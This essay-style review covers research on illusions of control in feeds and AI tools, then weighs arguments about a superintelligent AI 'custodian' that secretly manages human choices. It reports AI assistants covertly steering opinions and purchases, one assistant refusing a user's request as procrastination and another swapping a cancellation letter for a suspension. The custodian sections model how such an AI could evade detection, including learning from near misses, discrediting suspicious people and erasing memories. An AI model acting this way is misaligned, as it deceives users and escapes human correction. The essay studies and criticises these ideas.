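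In *The illusion of control: Placebo effects of control settings*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a Twitter feed with a slider for choosing how popular the posts should be. Some sliders worked, and others randomized the feed. People were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with having no slider. When the feed didn't match what people had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

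This seems to contradict the chocolate experiments, in which an empty choice had no effect on satisfaction. But the random slider had some use, because the feed showed ten posts at a time and moving the slider brought up new ones for anyone bored by the first ten.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, removed this advantage in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025) by letting everyone scroll through as many posts as they liked. They had 762 American adults browse a feed for a minute with a working slider, a random slider, no slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between people with a working slider and people with a random feed and no slider. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users, closer in design to the original, also found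 little difference.

The average was small partly because only 28% of people with the random slider touched it. Those who did were slightly more satisfied, apparently because they felt more in control. The researchers estimated that using the slider raised the chance of a high score for feeling in control from 8% to 12%. But people chose whether to use it, so users may have differed from non-users in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

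In the follow-up, people who ignored their slider also felt more in control than people without one, though they were no more satisfied. They may have meant that they could have changed the feed, just as the people who never pressed the switch could have stopped the noise.

Users also have trouble judging controls that work. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a review, describes a study by Loecherbach in which people could adjust how varied their feed was. Their perception of the feed's variety did not correlate with its actual variety, so users seem unlikely to notice when a control has no effect.

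A broken control can do real harm. Facebook once had a "Friends Only" setting for sharing data, but still passed the data to outside apps that those friends used. Users could not have discovered this from their feeds. According to Hsu and colleagues, it led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement.

### Dummy and limited controls in AI tools

People can also believe that an AI is helping them when it isn't. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants did a pointing task believing they had AI support, though they had none. They expected to do better, and most reported noticing some support. But after the task, they rated the experience no higher than without the supposed AI.

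In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 people in Britain a choice between two chatbots. One had five stars for performance and the other had three, but both ran on the same model. When people saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star chatbot. When they also saw an energy label that rated the three-star chatbot B and the five-star one F, 39.3% chose the three-star one.

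Among people who had seen the label, those who picked the efficient chatbot were less satisfied with it (median 5.33, against 6.00 for the other chatbot) and thought its answers were worse. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. Another possible explanation is that people who pick a green product are harder to please. The researchers did not assign chatbots at random, which would have tested this. If it is a placebo effect, an empty choice can lower satisfaction as easily as raise it, depending on what people think they have chosen.

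Limited but genuine control has had better results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 180 people decided whether to rely on a model's predictions. When they could adjust the predictions within limits, 73.9% relied on the model, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference (63.9% against 60.2%). But relying on a model doesn't show that people felt free. They may have accepted the adjustable model simply because they expected to improve its predictions.

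Microsoft researchers found something similar with an AI agent for spreadsheets. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people use the agent with and without a "plan mode", in which it asked questions and drew up a plan for them to edit before it started. They rated the agent more highly with plan mode, although the finished spreadsheets were no better. They may have valued control over the plan, or just liked being asked, like the students who gave their views on a goal that was already set.

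Users may mind losing controls they have already had. In *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for designing one's own feed, participants tried different sets of controls in different orders. Of the five who moved from a set with more features to one with fewer, four named something they wanted back. Five people is very few, but the care-home residents also seemed to mind losing the scheduled visits they had come to count on.

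### Discovering that Facebook filters the feed

Facebook does not show people everything their friends post. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them didn't know this. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough. Some had drawn conclusions about their friendships from not seeing friends' posts, which Facebook was hiding.

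People who had been on Facebook for longer were no more likely to know about the filter. All 15 people who knew about it had adjusted their feed with Facebook's settings, which six of the others had never done. They may have discovered the filter by adjusting their feed, or they may have used the settings because they already knew about it. Most of the participants had been covertly steered in their everyday lives without noticing, which no laboratory experiment could have shown.

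The researchers then showed each person their own feed next to everything their friends had posted. Many were shocked, and one compared the experience to "waking up in 'the Matrix'". Nineteen of the 40 were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts, including some who had already known about the filter. Nine thought Facebook had no right to decide what they should see.

The anger often faded during the interview. When participants could rearrange the feed as they liked, they moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility, but only 17% of the posts. Many of the hidden posts were exchanges between friends, such as birthday greetings, that did not involve the participants. By the end, 21 people had come to appreciate the filter.

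Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feed as before the study, and six were less satisfied. Even if all ten people who didn't reply had become less satisfied, 60% of the 40 would not have. Twenty-one had started trying to influence what they saw, for instance by sorting posts by date or being choosier about what they "liked". Three used Facebook less, including one who quit because she felt it had lied to her.

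Eslami and colleagues conclude that knowing about the filter strengthened people's feelings of control. The evidence for this is weaker than for satisfaction, because the email asked only whether people's satisfaction or habits had changed. The evidence about control comes from participants' comments, and there was no comparison group.

The study's circumstances were also unusually favourable. People spent up to three hours with a tool that showed them exactly what they had missed, most of which turned out to be dull, and they could influence the filter afterwards. Someone who learns from a news story that a company has been filtering her feed gets no such reassurance, and she might stay angry for longer if she couldn't change the settings.

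### Secret experiments on users

For a week in January 2012, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University altered the feeds of 689,003 people, hiding some posts that contained positive or negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Facebook had not asked the users for permission and relied on its general terms of use.

After the results came out in June 2014, people on Twitter expressed shock and outrage that Facebook was "LITERALLY playing with users' emotions" (Hallinan et al., 2019). An effect of one word in a thousand can't explain a reaction on that scale. People seem to have objected to the secrecy and to the attempt itself. Most had no way to know whether they had been in the experiment, so their reaction mainly shows what people think of secret manipulation when they hear about it. The outcry is closer to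 a survey about a hypothetical nudge than to a report of how the altered feeds felt. People who had felt nothing wrong that week also had no reason to post about it.

The second case took place on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. They presented the accounts as real people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, they used an AI to guess the other person's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts, so it could tailor its argument. The people who found out could at least look up what had happened to them.

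The researchers reported in a draft of their results that the AI earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters, and that no user had suggested that AI wrote the comments. The users' silence is striking because they were practised debaters who cared about the subject. However, the forum forbids accusing others of arguing in bad faith, so some may have kept suspicions to themselves.

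The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. Many users were furious, the moderators complained to the university, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish. As a result, they never did the most useful follow-up, asking the people who had awarded deltas whether they still held their new opinions and regarded them as their own. A person might be angry about the fake trauma counsellor and still think the argument was good.

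### AI that steers what people write and buy

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. People who used the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without help. The assistant's users also leaned that way in a later survey, though most had not noticed that it was biased.

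Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 people, who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and a majority were unaware of both the bias and its influence on them. Neither warning people before they wrote nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. The suggestions had an effect beyond that of the arguments they contained, so new information doesn't fully explain the shift.

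The failure of the warnings is more worrying than the finding that disclosed defaults still work. Someone who learns that a company ticked a box for her can untick it, but learning that her writing assistant is biased gives her nothing comparable to undo, because she has already turned its suggestions into her own sentences. The experiments measured attitudes soon after one writing task, so they can't show whether the change lasts or whether daily users become more alert to the assistant's bias.

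Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot with no advertisements, with labelled ones, or with unlabelled ones worked into its answers. People struggled to spot the advertisements and gave higher ratings to the answers with unlabelled ones. Once they knew about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. The same answers could therefore get good ratings before disclosure and bad ones after it, which is a reason to distrust satisfaction scores from uninformed users.

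In 2026, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported a larger test in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, which gave sponsored books a better position, 22% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61% did. Most people did not detect the steering, and fewer than one in ten detected it when the researchers instructed the chatbot to hide its purpose. Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect.

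People may have been happy with the sponsored books, and the stakes were low. Still, a shift of about 40 percentage points is larger than the effect of most defaults in the nudge experiments, and the shoppers were talking to the system that was steering them.

### How much say people have over an AI

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that chatbots give people an illusion of high agency. People can ask a chatbot anything and reject any answer, so they seem to be in charge. But a chatbot usually gives one answer where a search engine gives a list, and it rarely indicates what it has left out. It may then offer several ways to continue, which lets the person choose the next step but draws attention away from whether the last answer was right.

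Ghosh and colleagues did not test this argument with an experiment. A defender of chatbots could reply that search engines also determine what people see first, and that people can ask a chatbot for the opposite view in one sentence. On that view, whether people have less say than before depends on how often they ask.

It is also unclear whether people have the illusion of control. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of 153 chatbot users, satisfaction averaged 4.22 out of 5, but perceived control averaged only 3.33. Many users apparently liked the results without feeling in control of them, so their satisfaction would be a poor measure of their sense of autonomy.

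People can feel in control without making the decisions themselves. Participants in *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) designed displays of health data with the help of an AI, and generally felt in control even though the AI made many of the design choices. They felt less in control when it did something they hadn't intended, such as adding a "move goal multiplier" that nobody had requested. This fits Deci and Ryan's view that autonomy means endorsing what happens. The finding also implies that an AI good at predicting what people want could make nearly all their decisions before they felt any loss of control.

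Who is in charge may matter more to people. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four kinds of household robot. On a five-point scale, people expected to feel about 0.9 points less control over a robot that they had programmed and that then acted alone than over one they steered themselves. They expected to lose about 2 points with a robot that a stranger operated remotely, and nearly as much with an autonomous one that its manufacturer had programmed. The sample was tiny, and because nobody used a robot, the study measured only expectations. In the nudge experiments, expectations tended to be more negative than experience.

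People's immediate feelings of agency can also differ from their considered judgements. When people cause something to happen, they tend to perceive the action and the result as closer together in time than they really were. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used this effect to measure agency in two experiments in which people told a computer to do something. By this measure, people felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. Yet when asked, they judged that they had caused the outcome, provided that it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. Someone who runs her life through an AI might therefore sincerely report that she caused the results without the ordinary feeling of having caused them.

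### When the AI does something else

An assistant that remembers its users can hold them to what they used to want. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collected 118 public reports of such problems and practices. In one, an assistant refused to write another image prompt and called the request procrastination, because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. Yang searched for such cases, so the reports show that this can happen but not how often.

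Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people. The assistant either openly resisted the user's instruction or appeared to follow it but wrote a letter suspending an arrangement that the user had asked to cancel. Open resistance made people less likely to send a letter, but the letters they sent matched the instruction. When the assistant substituted the suspension letter, 75% of people sent it.

Eleven of the people who sent the letter asking to suspend said at the end that they still wanted to cancel. They had sent a letter that contradicted their stated intention, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended a face they had turned down. The others may have decided that suspending was good enough, so the 75% is a poor measure of how many people the assistant misled. Still, the experiment shows how an AI can change what someone decides while leaving her free to press "send",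 and a company that counted only completed tasks would see almost nothing wrong.

The limits that people set for AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, can be similarly unreliable. Some companions can now store memories and send messages unprompted. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code of 12 open-source projects, including companions, ordinary assistants and components for building them. In some systems, the program itself enforces a limit, such as not messaging a user who has asked to be left alone, while in others the limit is only an instruction that the language model may not follow. Users can't tell from the conversation which kind of limit they have.

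The researchers analyzed code but did not run the systems to see how often limits failed. The analysis covers open-source projects, so commercial companions could be better or worse. But it identifies a kind of dummy control that is harder to detect than a random slider, because it may work for months before the model fails to follow it.

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. The women understood how the companions worked, and had often set the timers that activated them, but still experienced them as making their own choices. Knowing how an arrangement works evidently doesn't always change how it feels. But these women were devoted users who had chosen the arrangement, and most considered the companion a romantic partner.

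### Staying, leaving and resenting the company

Studies of platforms are more realistic than an experiment with a playing card because users have lived with managed choices for years, and those choices have affected their friendships, privacy and opinions. But most of the studies with long exposure lack comparison groups, and the controlled experiments with AI lasted minutes or hours. The Facebook experiment randomly assigned people during their ordinary use of the platform, but it measured the words they wrote, not how free they felt.

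Many users may also put up with being managed partly because they know they can leave. But some may stay only because their friends are there, so the fact that just one of Eslami's participants reported quitting doesn't show that the other 29 who replied had freely accepted the filter.

It is also hard to separate resentment of steering from resentment of whoever does it. One of Eslami's participants felt like a mouse in an experiment but accepted this in exchange for a free service. People who call a chatbot's advertisements manipulative may be objecting more to the sales pitch than to the influence. They might mind less if a charity used the same techniques to get them to exercise, or they might mind more, as some people did when the government rather than an employer wanted them to save. A fair test would run the same filter under different owners and for different purposes, and let people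 discover it.

The public outcries are the least representative evidence. People who are indifferent to a secret experiment rarely write to say so, and journalists quote the angriest posts. Eslami and colleagues recruited 40 people to resemble the American population in age, sex, race and income, and found that their anger was mostly followed by acceptance. These participants are probably a better guide to ordinary users than the thousands who complained online about Facebook in 2014. They were still self-selected, however, because all of them had agreed to spend an afternoon talking about their feeds.

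## Arguments about an AI custodian that manages human choices

The Facebook users who learned about the filter could change their settings or close their accounts, but people under an AI custodian could not escape it, and it would manage far more than their news. Nobody can test such an arrangement, so the arguments for and against it rely mostly on thought experiments.

### A hidden guardian and an open ruler

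*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes twelve possible futures, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises. In one, the AI is a *protector god* that knows and can do almost anything. It makes people as happy as it can, but only in ways that preserve their feeling of control over their own destiny, and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. For example, it might prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that looked like luck.

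In another scenario, the AI is a *benevolent dictator*. Everybody knows that it runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. Tegmark imagines it dividing the Earth into sectors for people with different tastes, such as art, religion or wild nature. People can move between sectors whenever they like, but nobody may build weapons or a rival AI. People therefore choose within stated limits, whereas the protector god steers them covertly.

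Tegmark sees advantages and drawbacks in both.

| | Protector god | Benevolent dictator |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantages** | People feel that their lives have meaning, and mostly make their own decisions | Poverty, disease and nearly all crime disappear, and people benefit from everything the AI can invent |
| **Drawbacks** | The AI lets some preventable suffering happen so as not to give itself away, and people have much worse technology than it could provide | Some people want more say but keep quiet because resistance would be suicidal, and achievements feel pointless because the AI could do everything better |

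The quiet dissenters make it hard to establish that most people approve of the dictator. If people think it is dangerous to object, neither a survey nor an absence of protest shows how many of them accept its rule.

A review of the book, *When Machines Run Amok*, describes the protector god as allowing people "the illusion that we're still in control". This is only partly accurate, because a woman who chose her job without interference is right to feel that she chose it. She is mistaken only in thinking that nobody could have overruled her.

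The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, also asked the public which of the twelve futures they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 people. Anyone could take part, so the results probably reflect the views of people who follow Tegmark's work more than those of the public. Even a representative survey could measure only expected autonomy, because respondents who vote for the protector god know about the AI, while many of the people living under it would not. In the nudge experiments, expected autonomy tended to be lower than experienced autonomy.

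### The argument in three premises

The argument that managed choices could be enough goes like this:

1. People's need for autonomy is only a need to feel autonomous.
2. A custodian can make people feel autonomous by giving them managed choices.
3. A custodian can either prevent people from discovering the management or make the discovery harmless.
4. Therefore, a custodian can meet people's need for autonomy while holding all decisive power.

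The protector god depends heavily on the third premise. The benevolent dictator has much less to hide, but it makes the second premise harder to defend, because people would have to feel autonomous while knowing that an AI was in charge.

### Whether feeling autonomous is enough

Some philosophers think only experiences can make a person's life go well or badly for her. If they are right, a custodian that never affects how her life feels can't harm her, and the first premise looks plausible.

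Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, a thought experiment from 1974, is the best known objection to this view. The machine can give people any experience they want, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They don't know they are in it. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, not just experience doing them.

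Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's thought experiment to 79 students, and 84% chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine had disregarded the terms of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

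Some may also have refused because they preferred to keep the life they had, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in 2010. He asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. One group read nothing about their real lives, another read that they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third read that they were millionaire artists in Monaco.

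Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether by asking about a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

| Choice | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine or stay in reality | 79 | 84% |
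| Stay in the machine or leave for an unspecified life | 24 | 54% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for prison | 24 | 13% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for luxury in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| For Boris, if the machine is much more enjoyable | 77 | 45% |
| For Boris, if both lives are equally happy | 81 | 90% |

The Monaco result is the best evidence of status quo bias. Leaving offered both reality and luxury, yet half of the students chose to stay. With only 24 students, however, the true figure could easily be 30% or 70%. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that staying could be rational, since people who left would lose everyone they knew. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks biases may explain these choices, and points out that users of the virtual world Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences.

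Rowland's 90% result seems to show that people care about more than how life feels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their choice, and that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said it made no difference. This defence is reasonable, but even people who cared about reality only slightly would choose it if everything else were equal. The results fit Rowland's suggestion that people value reality but will give it up for enough pleasure.

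Two surveys by Weijers happen to test the first premise more directly. In 2011, he told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60% of 124 thought Boris should choose the machine. In 2012, he told another group that people in the machine only felt as though they made autonomous decisions, and 55% of 77 chose the machine for him. So replacing actual autonomy with a sense of autonomy may have put off very few people. However, these were different students in different years, and a rough 95% interval for the change in support runs from a drop of 20 percentage points to a rise of 8.

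The experience machine is also much worse than Tegmark's protector god scenario, in which people marry each other and build real houses. The machine's users have no real friends and do nothing. According to the essay *Contact with reality*, being in a machine doesn't even determine how much contact with reality a person has.

People seem to care whether they would lose their family and friends. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, asked 140 American adults about a machine that simulates other people, and 42% thought it would be best for them to accept a place in it. Among another 101 who read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. Much of people's attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people. A custodian would not take those people away, so someone could consistently refuse the machine and accept the custodian.

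A closer comparison is the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman. He is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people judge his life to be worse than that of a man who is right about such things. A hidden custodian would also deceive people about the basis of their lives, though for their benefit.

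These examples concern what people value, and a person can value something without becoming ill or miserable for lack of it, so they don't show that people have a psychological need for actual autonomy. A more direct objection is Deci and Ryan's view that an unmet need harms even people who say they are content. But it assumes, contrary to the first premise, that feeling autonomous is not enough to meet the need.

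### The kindly master

Republican political philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome, would object to a custodian even if everyone under it flourished. Their standard example is a slave whose gentle master lets him do as he likes. In an interview with Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit explained that for the Romans, having a master made a person unfree, however kind the master was.

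In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices more or less at will. An employer who could fire people for their political opinions dominates them, even if he never does, because they speak freely only with his permission. Interference includes removing or replacing options, threatening to do so, and misleading people about what their options are. A person may be dominated without knowing it, and if she finds out years later, she learns that she was less free than she thought.

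By this definition, both of Tegmark's AIs dominate everyone. The protector god's secrecy doesn't lessen its domination and probably worsens it, because misleading people about their options is itself interference. *Digital Domination* (2025) also applies the republican idea of freedom to AI, including the claim that people can be unfree without experiencing any interference.

Pettit contrasts domination with subordination, which the philosopher Niko Kolodny considers the more serious wrong. Subordination requires the weaker party to be aware of the other's greater power, so people who knew nothing of the protector god could not be its subordinates. So although both philosophers object to masters, they can disagree about whether it matters that people don't know they have one. Kolodny also thinks that only natural persons can subordinate each other, which would seem to rule out an AI anyway.

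According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, republicans want to limit a master's power or make people less dependent on him, rather than find them a nicer master. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

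Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that people could have this kind of control over a superintelligent AI. They would need to recognise when it had interfered wrongly and have an effective way to contest what it did. If the AI is far more intelligent than they are, they may not understand its reasons well enough to recognise this. Rost thinks better institutions could solve some problems of such a government, such as how to limit its scope, but not this one. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate people.

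Some critics think that republicans are really worried about how likely interference is. If so, republicans would have little reason to object to a custodian that was certain never to interfere harmfully. Others point out that parents have great power over their children, and few people think children would be better off without it. But children grow up and leave, whereas people under a custodian would remain in its care until they died.

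A defender of the first premise could reply to Pettit that people are the best judges of their own autonomy. If a woman says she runs her own life, it seems arrogant for a philosopher to tell her that she doesn't. Isaiah Berlin warned that such arrogance is dangerous, because rulers who claim to know what people truly want can force it on them and call it freedom.

This is a serious reply, but Berlin was worried about rulers who ignore people's protests, and it doesn't follow that anyone who isn't protesting is free. A good judge also needs to know the relevant facts. If the woman knows all about the custodian and still says that she runs her own life, her opinion deserves a lot of weight. But if the custodian has hidden from her, she is mistaken about the situation she is judging. The reply supports the benevolent dictator much more strongly than the protector god.

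### Whether a custodian could produce the feeling

The second premise has some experimental support, since people steered by magicians or defaults mostly said they felt free. A superintelligent AI should be better at steering people than a magician. It also wouldn't have to rely on tricks, because most everyday choices don't threaten its power. If someone under the benevolent dictator wants to move from the art sector to the wilderness, the AI can let her.

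It would be harder to satisfy people who want power itself, such as a vote on the rules that apply in every sector or on whether to switch the AI off. If the vote counts, the custodian no longer holds all decisive power. To keep that power, it could rig the result or openly refuse to hold a vote. So the second premise depends partly on how many people care about such decisions, and on whether choosing where to live would make up for having no say in them.

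Too much help can also leave people with nothing to do for themselves. The essay *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) imagines an AI whose goal is for someone to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. She would have had $1,000,000 even if she had done nothing, because the AI would have predicted that and given her the full amount, yet she appears to have made almost all of the money herself.

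Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does. The table adds two lower earnings to the original example.

| What she earns | Total if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The second AI gives her far more money but interferes less, because every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. Once the first AI has handed over $250 and left, she will be poor if she stops working, so her choice still has an effect. But the AI gave her so little only because it had foreseen that she wouldn't stop, so Yudkowsky thinks the AI, not she, determined how much she ended up with.

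People who believe that help will always come may also stop trying. An AI could lie about how reliable its help is, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do. His objection also applies to the first premise, although it is based on what people want, not on evidence of what they need.

Yudkowsky suggests that instead of managing people's choices, a powerful AI could improve the rules the world works by and then leave people alone. The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes, as engineers use gravity when they design aeroplanes, without expecting exceptions to it. Courts similarly follow precedent so that people can predict the law and plan around it.

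One reader of the essay objected that the rules people would want might be very complicated. A rule against cruelty, for instance, needs someone to decide what is cruel, and an AI that decided every case would be the kind of meddling god Yudkowsky hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict human judges, even when their decisions are complex, because human minds work in similar ways. He conceded that beings smarter than humans would be harder to predict.

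Fixed rules would give people much more actual autonomy than constant adjustments to their individual lives, because nobody would cancel the consequences of their choices. Pettit would still object if the AI could rewrite the rules whenever it liked. Even so, the custodian could give people a mostly accurate sense of autonomy.

### How long a custodian could keep its secret

A simple model shows how hard it might be to prevent discovery. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a custodian secretly manages ten of a person's choices each day, and that she has a one in a thousand chance of seeing through each one. Over a year, she makes 3,650 managed choices. If the chances are independent, the probability that she sees through at least one is

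1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97%.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery is much lower than experimenters have achieved with switched photographs, although nobody saw through equivoque. A superintelligent AI might do far better than either. The next table shows the results for smaller chances of discovery, still assuming independence.

| Chance of seeing through each choice | One person in a year | One person in 80 years | At least one of 1,000 people in a year |
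|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 25% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.04% | 3% | 31% |

With eight billion people, the chance of someone noticing any given managed choice would have to be about 1 in 42 trillion for the custodian to have even odds of going a year undetected. A custodian could improve its odds by managing fewer choices. One that intervened once a decade to prevent a war would have much less to hide than one that arranged everyone's daily meals.

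The chances would not be independent, because the custodian could learn from near misses, for instance by noticing when someone hesitates and changing its methods. If it cut the chance of discovery from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 after the first 30 days, the probability that a given person sees through at least one choice in the first year would fall from 97% to about 47%. The first month would account for nearly half of the remaining risk.

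People also differ in how often they see through managed choices. Suppose that half of them would never notice anything and the other half would see through one choice in 500. The average would still be one in a thousand, but only about 50% of people would discover anything in a year, because the same people would keep making the discoveries. The custodian could then manage fewer of the observant people's choices, or manage them more carefully.

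On the other hand, one strange coincidence is easy to dismiss, but ten friends who compare coincidences may see a pattern that none of them would have seen alone. The custodian could try to limit what they tell each other by blocking messages or making the most suspicious people look foolish. But it would then have to hide this interference too, because missing messages are also clues.

An AI custodian would also have to keep its explanations consistent. Tegmark points out that a signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return, so a planet-sized AI could have global thoughts only about as fast as a human. The custodian might therefore leave everyday choices to local parts, and two parts could give neighbours different explanations for the same event before coordinating.

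The model may overestimate the danger to the custodian, because a person can see through one choice without exposing the custodian. A man who finds that his job application vanished must also realise that an AI was responsible, rather than a careless clerk, and then convince others. He might instead blame himself, as some people did when they noticed the switched photographs. In Conn's summary, many people doubt the protector god's existence, which implies that others believe in it. Tegmark's AI can evidently survive considerable suspicion, as long as nobody can prove that it exists.

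### Making discovery harmless

Even if the custodian can't keep its secret, the third premise can still be true as long as discovery does no harm. The Facebook users' anger often faded, which gives some hope that it wouldn't. People might also come to accept a custodian they couldn't remove, as they seem to do with other restrictions that are certain.

But Facebook's users could check what the filter had hidden, whereas someone who discovered a hidden custodian could check very little, since it might have arranged the evidence. She would also have reason to doubt choices it had never influenced. If she learned that it had introduced her to her husband, she might wonder whether it had also arranged for her to love him, and she would have little reason to believe its assurance that it hadn't.

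The custodian could instead erase her memory of the discovery. In Nozick's later version of the experience machine, users forget that they plugged in, so the knowledge doesn't spoil their pleasure. This would solve the custodian's problem, and people's sense of autonomy would survive. But it is hard to think of a greater interference with actual autonomy than deleting what someone has learned about her own life. Anyone who fully accepts the first premise has to say that the deletion takes nothing she needs, which is a good reason to doubt the premise.

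### Sustaining a secret or sustaining acceptance

Offering choices within disclosed limits avoids most of these problems, because people can't expose a limit they already know about. The custodian has to keep people willing to accept the limits instead of keeping them unaware of them.

A benevolent dictator can regain acceptance more easily than a hidden custodian can regain secrecy. If a tenth of the population resents the dictator this year, the dictator can explain itself better or relax a rule, and some of those people may change their minds. Once someone proves that a hidden custodian exists, it can't become secret again unless it tampers with people's memories or discredits the proof. To stay hidden, it also has to let people suffer when a rescue would look suspicious.

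But people would have to keep accepting the arrangement while fully understanding their position. Some might always find it humiliating that nothing they decide can affect who rules them. The limits might also tighten. Rost argues that if an AI does every task better than any human institution, there will be constant pressure to give it more tasks. People who had accepted six rules might then face a seventh. This may matter because care-home residents seemed to fare badly after losing something they had come to count on.

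It would be hard to tell whether people accepted an AI custodian or were merely resigned to it. Tegmark notes that some hierarchies hold together mainly through benefits and others mainly through fear, and that some let people leave while others don't. A government has a practical reason to care what people think, because treating them badly enough risks an uprising. A custodian with all decisive power would face no such risk, so it would need their acceptance only because it had the goal of meeting their need for autonomy. If it had any other reason to report success, nobody could correct it.

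The two approaches can also overlap. An AI could announce that it exists and publish its rules, but secretly steer people towards liking them. It would then have to maintain both the secret and people's acceptance, and a single discovery could end both.

An open custodian could also let people set some of the limits themselves, as Andrea did with the cupboard. For example, they might ban a dangerous technology and instruct the AI not to lift the ban without a year's notice. This would meet Pettit's objection for that rule, provided they really could lift the ban and the AI could not stop them. But an AI that people could overrule on every important matter would no longer be a custodian.
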